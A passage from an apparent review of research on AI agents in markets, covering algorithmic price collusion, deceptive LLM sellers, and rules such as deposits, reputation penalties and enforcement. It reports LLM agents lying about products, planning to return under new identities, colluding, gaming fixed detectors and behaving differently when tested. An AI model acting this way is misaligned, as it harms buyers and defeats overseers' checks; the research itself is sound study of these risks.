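In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested directly whether sellers retaliate against price cuts. They copied a running market, including each agent's history and the upcoming random numbers, and forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for a round. Any difference between the rival's next price in the copy and in the original was a response to the cut. When they applied this test to Q-learning algorithms like those of Calvano and colleagues, the rival cut its price by 1.3 times as much as the first seller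 had and the first seller lost money, so the original finding holds up.

Of nine language models that set prices by only following a prompt, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Tran and Yu also found that an agent told to care only about the current round showed the same correlation between its prices and its rival's earlier prices that Fish and colleagues had observed. A seller may follow a price cut simply because doing so is profitable, so the correlation alone isn't evidence of punishment.

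Tran and Yu then used reinforcement learning, with profit as the reward, to train small models to set prices. Models trained against copies of themselves learned to add a fixed markup and ignore their rivals, which kept prices near the competitive level. Models trained against a rival that copied their last price learned to keep prices high but did not learn to respond to price cuts. Models trained against a rival that kept undercutting them learned to match its cuts.

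An owner who sees only profits can't tell models that ignore price cuts from models that match them. Two copies of a model that ignores cuts earned 1.50 times the competitive profit, and two copies of one that matches them earned 1.49 times. But a seller that cuts its price by 10% earns more against a model that ignores the cut and less against one that matches it. If an owner copied models that ignore cuts and one copy happened to charge 10% less, that copy would earn more than the others and spread.

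Matching price cuts protects high prices better, but not completely. Only four of the nine models trained against the undercutting rival kept prices high and made a 10% cut unprofitable. Cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the rival matched them, because the sellers had settled above the monopoly price.

In a large market, one seller with a simple rule may be enough to bring prices down. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, analysed $N$ sellers of identical goods whose strategies are all best replies to one another. One seller then switches to a no-regret rule, which in the long run earns about as much as the best single fixed price would have earned against the same rival prices. If that seller previously earned no more than the median, the average market price falls to at most about

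$$\frac{\ln N+1}{N}$$

of the maximum. This is 60% with four sellers, 33% with ten and 6% with 100.

Collina and colleagues describe the switch as a person taking over from an AI agent, but software can also follow a no-regret rule. Such a rule secures a share of the total profit that doesn't depend on the number of rivals. With $N$ sellers the average share is $1/N$, so in a large enough market the seller with the rule must earn more than average, and selection within that market would favour it. The main exception is when the other agents recognise the switch and adapt their strategies to it, which can keep prices high.

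### Traders that hold back

Traders can collude by trading less. Suppose two traders learn an asset's true value before anyone else. The more they buy or sell, the closer the price moves to that value and the less they earn on each unit, so both would earn more if both traded less. In Tran and Yu's version of this market, two traders who would each earn $100 by competing would each earn $112.50 by maximising their joint profit. But if only one of them then switched to the amount that was best for itself, it would earn about $127 and the other about $84.

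Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated such markets with Q-learning traders and found that the traders held back in two ways. One was through the threat of punishment, which they learned to use when there was little random trading by others and prices did not closely track the asset's value. After a large price movement, which suggested that somebody had traded too much, they all traded aggressively for a while.

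Under other conditions, the algorithms traded less aggressively because of a flaw in how they learned. Aggressive trades have more variable results, so a few unlucky losses could make an algorithm abandon them before it learned that they paid well on average. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

The second kind of collusion is vulnerable to a trader that learns better. Tran and Yu reproduced it and found that when one trader became more aggressive, it earned more and the other never reacted. Dou and colleagues accept that better algorithms could disrupt the collusion, but think traders are unlikely to adopt them because rivals would upgrade too and everyone's profits would shrink.

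That argument assumes that owners look ahead. Selection involves no foresight, so a better learner that appeared by chance would earn more than its rivals and spread, even if all the traders ended up poorer. In Vega-Redondo's model, sellers who copied others ruined their own market in the same way. Dou and colleagues gave all their traders the same algorithm with the same settings, so their simulations could not show this.

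### One prompt for both sellers

Collusion is more likely to survive this kind of selection when all the sellers in a market change together. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) gave two sellers the same strategic instructions. After each set of simulated markets, another language model read both sellers' records and rewrote the instructions for both. The sellers already charged more than the competitive price before the first rewrite. After three rewrites, their prices were steadier and their profits more evenly divided, and the new instructions also worked in markets that the rewriting model had not seen.

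Total profit did not change significantly. The main statistical evidence for better coordination is that each seller's profit moved closer to its monopoly level (p = 0.03), but this evidence is fairly weak because the test was one of several comparisons.

Because the sellers share a prompt, neither can use a new instruction to get ahead of the other, so the pressure acts on the group. The process resembles copying the most profitable pair of sellers into every new market, which favoured the colluding 30-unit agents. But Tian kept revising a single prompt, so different prompts never competed for copies.

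In all these experiments, from Calvano and colleagues' algorithms to Tian's sellers, no agent left the market because it ran out of money, and none was copied because it earned more than its rivals.

Experimenters could test this directly by starting many separate markets with Lee's four models, letting the sellers keep their earnings, and charging them for the text they write. They would replace each bankrupt seller with a copy of the richest seller in its own market in half of the runs, and of the richest type across all markets in the other half. Lee's figures suggest that prices would tend to fall when replacements are copied from the same market and stay high when they are copied from the richest type overall. Both predictions could be wrong, because Lee tested no market in which one seller faced three that ran a different model, which is the situation a new type of seller faces when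 it first appears.

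## How market rules change which agents profit

Selection favours whatever behaviour a market's rules make profitable, so a new rule can change which agents spread even if no agent changes. For example, Pilgrim and colleagues' two payment rules made accurate agents profitable in one market and terse agents profitable in the other. Owners, platforms and regulators can also influence selection in other ways, such as by changing whether a dishonest agent can start again under a new name or how soon an owner copies the most profitable agents.

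| Rule | Step it acts on | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for proven falsehood | Profit on each sale | Lying earns less when somebody can prove it |
| Verification before payment | Payment | Unfinished or faulty work earns nothing |
| Lasting identity and reputation | Future sales | Past conduct follows an agent and its copies |
| Capital requirements | Entry and bankruptcy | Owners bear more of their agents' losses |
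| Longer evaluation periods | Copying | Late losses count before owners pick winners |
| Limits on wealth | Reinvestment | Winners gain less influence over prices |

### The Hayek machine

AI researchers faced badly designed market rules long before language models. The computer scientist Eric Baum built an economy of small programs that bid for control and kept their earnings. He described a first version in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996) and called the system the Hayek Machine in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999).

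Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, tested a later version on a puzzle in which the programs had to copy a stack of coloured blocks. The system paid a reward only when the whole stack was right, which could take hundreds of programs acting in turn. To divide the credit, it held an auction before each turn in which every program bid for control of the blocks, up to the amount it owned. The winner paid its bid to the previous winner and made its moves. It then either sold control to the next winner or, if it had finished the stack, collected the reward.

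Suppose a finished stack pays $10. The first program pays $4 for control, the second pays the first $7, and the third pays the second $9 and finishes the stack. Their profits are $3, $2 and $1. The first program's $4 leaves the economy because there is no previous winner to pay. A program that buys control for $7 and scatters the blocks might resell it for only $5 and lose $2.

Programs that became rich enough made mutated copies of themselves. The parent supplied the copy's starting capital and took about a tenth of its profit, so the parent lost money if the copy was useless. The system removed any program whose wealth fell below its starting capital. Programs also paid a tiny tax on every instruction they ran, which favoured those that ran fewer instructions.

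The best run solved almost 90% of puzzles with 200 blocks and three colours. The other learning methods that Baum and Durdanovic tried could solve puzzles with at most eight blocks. Both results depended on a built-in function that counted correctly placed blocks.

### Why parasites spread without property rights

Baum and Durdanovic credit this success to property rights and conservation of money. Under property rights, only one program owned the blocks at a time, and any other program had to buy control before it could move them or collect the reward.

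Earlier systems designed by John Holland had no such rule. Several programs could be active at once, and they usually shared the reward. If four programs earned $10 together, each got $2.50. A fifth that became active just before the payment would get $2 for doing nothing and reduce the other programs' shares to $2 each. It could also profit from an action that made the result worse, as long as the group still received some reward. Selection would then copy it along with the useful programs.

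Baum and Durdanovic tested the importance of property rights by letting lower bidders sometimes win the auction, with a probability proportional to their bids. An owner could no longer keep control by outbidding everyone else. These runs never solved puzzles with more than six blocks.

Money was conserved, so whatever one program paid, another received. If every new program instead got $10 from outside and spent it on control of a hopeless arrangement of blocks, older programs could get rich by selling to newcomers without ever finishing a stack. Whenever money entered from outside, by design or through a bug, the programs learned to collect it and stopped cooperating on the puzzle. Too high a tax drained the economy until only essentially random programs remained.

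An owner who keeps refilling the accounts of losing traders makes a similar mistake, because other agents can profit from those refills without forecasting well or doing anything else of value.

The Hayek machine also had an advantage that few real markets share. The outside world paid only for a correct stack, and checking the stack was easy.

### Deposits that liars forfeit

Lying is profitable when the extra profit exceeds the expected loss from being caught, and a fine increases that loss. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, using a simulated market where GPT-4o ran all the buyers and sellers. A seller earned $4 on a good product, $1 on a poor product it described honestly, and $6 on a poor product it described as good.

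In one version of the market, buyers could only rate sellers. In the other, sellers could also back a claim of good quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and received the deposit if the claim was false. A seller earned $2 more by lying than by selling a good product honestly, so lying with a deposit was unprofitable if more than a quarter of deceived buyers challenged the claim.

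Deposits reduced the average number of fraudulent sales per run from 45.8 to 14.0, even though total sales rose from 357 to 462. Sellers' combined profit rose by about 32%, and buyers' gains nearly doubled. When sellers received messages about a price war, fraudulent sales averaged 8.0 with deposits and 9.8 without, a smaller difference that could easily be chance with only five runs of each version.

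Budgets reset every round and no seller went bankrupt, so this market tested incentives but not selection. Selection would act on the payoffs. A seller that lies and loses its deposit ends the sale $2 poorer, while an honest seller of a good product ends it $4 richer.

### Payment only after proof

A client who pays only for verified work doesn't have to catch a liar afterwards. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes software that holds the client's money and releases it when the agent proves it has met the agreed goal. If the deadline comes first, the software refunds the client. Under such a contract, the junior developer who falsely promised an online shop within 14 days would earn nothing from winning the job.

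This protection covers only goals that someone can state precisely enough for software to check. A program can confirm that the shop was online by day 14, but it can't easily judge whether customers will like the design.

### Reputation when nobody knows the truth

Platforms often can't verify sellers' claims and see only complaints, some of them mistaken. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty for this situation in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*. Their language-model sellers wrote competing product descriptions. Even when the sellers were told to be honest, 63% to 80% of the features they added were false.

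The platform ignores complaints up to a threshold and lowers a seller's rating in proportion to any excess. The penalty is steeper for highly rated sellers, because buyers check those sellers' claims less. In the simulation, honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong penalty without a threshold.

The penalty alone barely changed what the sellers wrote. They lied much less only when the software also reminded them, after their rating fell, to reconsider their behavior. Selection would work without the reminder, because the penalty reduces a liar's sales whether or not the liar understands why. An owner who copies the best-selling agents would therefore copy fewer liars.

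The threshold also allows some lying. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake and the platform penalizes only complaint rates above 7.5%. If half of misled buyers complain, a seller can mislead about 5.6% of its customers without a penalty. If only a tenth complain, it can mislead half of its customers. When Yang and colleagues told language models to exploit the threshold, the models lied too much and lost their ratings. But under selection, no agent has to calculate the limit, because agents that happen to stay just below it would earn the most.

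### New names and other people's money

Reputation matters only to sellers that can't discard it. When Lei and colleagues questioned the sellers in the market without deposits, about 63% of their answers suggested plans to return under a new identity. All the sellers planned to cheat near the end, when bad ratings could no longer hurt them.

In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, Baxi (2026) proposes linking an agent's identity to a digital fingerprint of its model, so that any change to the model cancels its permissions. That would not be enough where owners copy prompts. In the arithmetic market, for example, the agents differed only in their prompts. The fingerprint would also have to cover the prompt and any stored memory, and a copy would have to inherit its parent's record.

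Requiring a deposit at registration makes it more expensive for an agent to start again under a new name. *AgentCity* (2026) requires every agent to deposit 1,000 units when it registers, and fines agents that fail to submit work they took on. If a seller can make an extra $300 by lying before its rating collapses, it loses money by repeating the scheme under new names if it forfeits a deposit of more than $300 each time.

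Capital requirements also discourage gambling with other people's money. In the earlier $300 bet with a 30% chance of winning, an owner who supplied only $100 gained on average because a lender bore most of the loss. If the owner had to supply more than about $129, the owner would lose money on average. But such requirements also exclude honest agents whose owners can't afford them.

### Slower copying and limits on wealth

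Longer evaluation periods help when bad behaviour takes time to reduce profit. The seller that lied about waterproof phone cases led for two months before the honest one overtook it, so an owner who copied the top earner every quarter instead of every month would have chosen the honest seller. But sellers can still behave badly near the end of a longer trial. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay in which sellers received 44% more negative feedback before they left the site. An owner can reduce this problem by holding back the last few months' earnings until most complaints have arrived.

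Limits on wealth slow reinvestment. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for AI agents, caps individual transactions and total budgets. Baxi would instead set each agent's ceiling by the lowest of three test scores, which measure whether it follows constraints, resists false information and changes its position when it should.

Such a limit can make prices more or less accurate. Capping each agent at half the wealth would keep the price of rain correct in the earlier pool of A and B, whose errors offset each other. But if the two agents are B and the perfectly accurate C, the same limit keeps the price at 55% when it would otherwise rise to the correct 60%. The limit must apply to an owner's accounts combined, or the owner can divide a winning agent's money among several copies.

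### Enforcement against collusion

A fine deters collusion if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection is at least as large as the extra profit from colluding. In the earlier market for identical goods, two colluding sellers each earned $1,800 a round, compared with $1,600 at the competitive price. If regulators detect collusion in a quarter of rounds, the fine has to be at least $800 per seller. An equal fine on both sellers doesn't change which of them has earned more. Such a fine matters most when owners copy the most profitable pairs across many markets, which would otherwise spread collusion.

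*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared enforcement to a written prohibition. Two firms run by language models repeatedly chose how much of each of two products to make. They could collude by dividing the market so that each dominated one product. The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in mixed pairs, and ran each set of rules 90 times.

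In the version with enforcement, a separate program checked the firms' output for signs of collusion. It issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could finally suspend a firm. Every round, the firms saw a notice of their current status. The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4, where 4 was severe.

| Rule | Average collusion score | Runs with severe collusion | Average total profit |
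|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 3.10 | 50.0% | $79,829 |
| Prompt forbidding collusion | 3.02 | 44.4% | $76,711 |
| Enforcement | 1.82 | 5.6% | $66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the score for all six combinations of models. The prohibition had little effect on average, and GPT-5 Mini's score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 under it. Enforcement required 427 fines and 12 suspensions over the 90 runs.

The main weakness is that the detector and the collusion score both relied on how far the firms specialised and how concentrated each market was. Firms that learned to avoid these patterns while keeping total output low would have looked competitive on both measures. The fall in profit doesn't prove that the firms colluded less, because it may partly reflect the fines.

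### Damages, warnings and a new competitor

Garra tested three remedies on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers under both earlier prompts, with seven runs for each combination. Under the prompt that warned against undermining profitability, prices averaged $1.73 without a remedy, compared with a competitive price of about $1.47. A warning that somebody was monitoring the market reduced the average to $1.58.

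Damages worked better, bringing it down to $1.51. The software reduced each seller's profit by an amount that grew with the size and duration of its overcharging and with the estimated chance of detection. Garra based this on a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which a fixed fine doesn't change the price a cartel eventually settles on. The cartel expects the same fine at any high price, so the fine gives it no reason to choose a lower price, whereas damages increase with each extra dollar of overcharging.

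The sellers didn't know about the damages and saw only their reduced profits. Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had noticed a regulator. Selection could act on the same deductions, since it doesn't require agents to understand the rule either.

The strongest remedy was a third seller that set random prices around $1.47. The two original sellers then averaged $1.33, below the new competitive price of $1.38. Part of this effect comes from the ordinary competition that any extra seller adds. A regulator could keep such a seller in the market regardless of its profit, so selection for profit would not remove it.

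Garra's warning worked better than Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' prohibition, but the models, markets and wording all differed. A prompt may sometimes help, but an owner can't rely on it without testing it on the particular model.

### A small change in payouts can switch behaviour

Increasing a penalty slightly may have no effect until the penalty passes a threshold. In the incentive half of Qian's study, 20 instances of Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose among 16 positions, with a table of payouts in their prompts. The ordinary reward was highest at position 12, but Qian wanted the agents to choose position 0 and offered a separate control bonus only there. Agents also earned a little for choosing the same position as their neighbours.

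Qian tried nine combinations of reward and bonus, running each eight times. In the three combinations where the bonus exceeded the top reward, all 20 agents chose position 0 in every measured round. In the other six, most runs ended with the agents at or near the top reward. Near the threshold, chance could decide the outcome. With a bonus of 6 and a top reward of 8.4, seven runs ended near the top reward and one near position 0.

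In a follow-up, Qian raised the bonus from 6 to 6.5, but this didn't move the agents to position 0. Lowering the top reward from 8.4 to 2.4 moved every agent there in all eight runs. Qian wanted to test a theory in which behaviour changes smoothly with incentives, but none of the 72 runs met the theory's conditions.

These agents responded to a payout table. They were not selected by wealth, since none went bankrupt and nobody copied the richest ones. An agent that reads the table can move to the better position at once. Under profit selection, the more profitable type would also change at the threshold, but the new type would take over gradually, and very slowly if the two payouts were close.

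### Rules can only price what somebody measures

The main objection to all these rules is that owners and regulators can reward or punish only what they can measure. Selection then favours agents that do well on those measures, even if they get worse in other ways. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game the fixed thresholds in their paper. Baxi's proposal avoids part of the problem by paying only for tasks that software can verify, which excludes open-ended creative work and exploratory research.

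Supporters of audits can reply that measurement can affect profit even when it is expensive and occasional. In the earlier translation market, a careless agent saves $70 on each job. If an expert checks a random 5% of translations, a $1,400 fine for each careless one it catches cancels that saving on average. At $100 per check, the audits add $5 to the average cost of a translation. The agent would also need to put down a deposit of at least $1,400, since it could otherwise go bankrupt instead of paying the fine.

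Baxi suggests repeating audits at random, with a probability that rises the longer an agent has gone without one. An agent's certification would also weaken over time, and failing an audit would immediately reduce its permissions. But Baxi's audits are special tests, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite research suggesting that models can behave differently when they think they're being tested. Checking a random sample of finished work makes it harder for an agent to adjust its behavior for the check, because it doesn't know which jobs an expert will inspect.

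Auditors can also add checks when they discover new faults, so more kinds of faults can affect profit. This works much better for common faults than for rare ones. If an agent makes a disastrous mistake in one job out of 10,000, auditors who check 5% of jobs will miss it 19 times out of 20. By the time anyone notices, the owner may have copied the agent many times.
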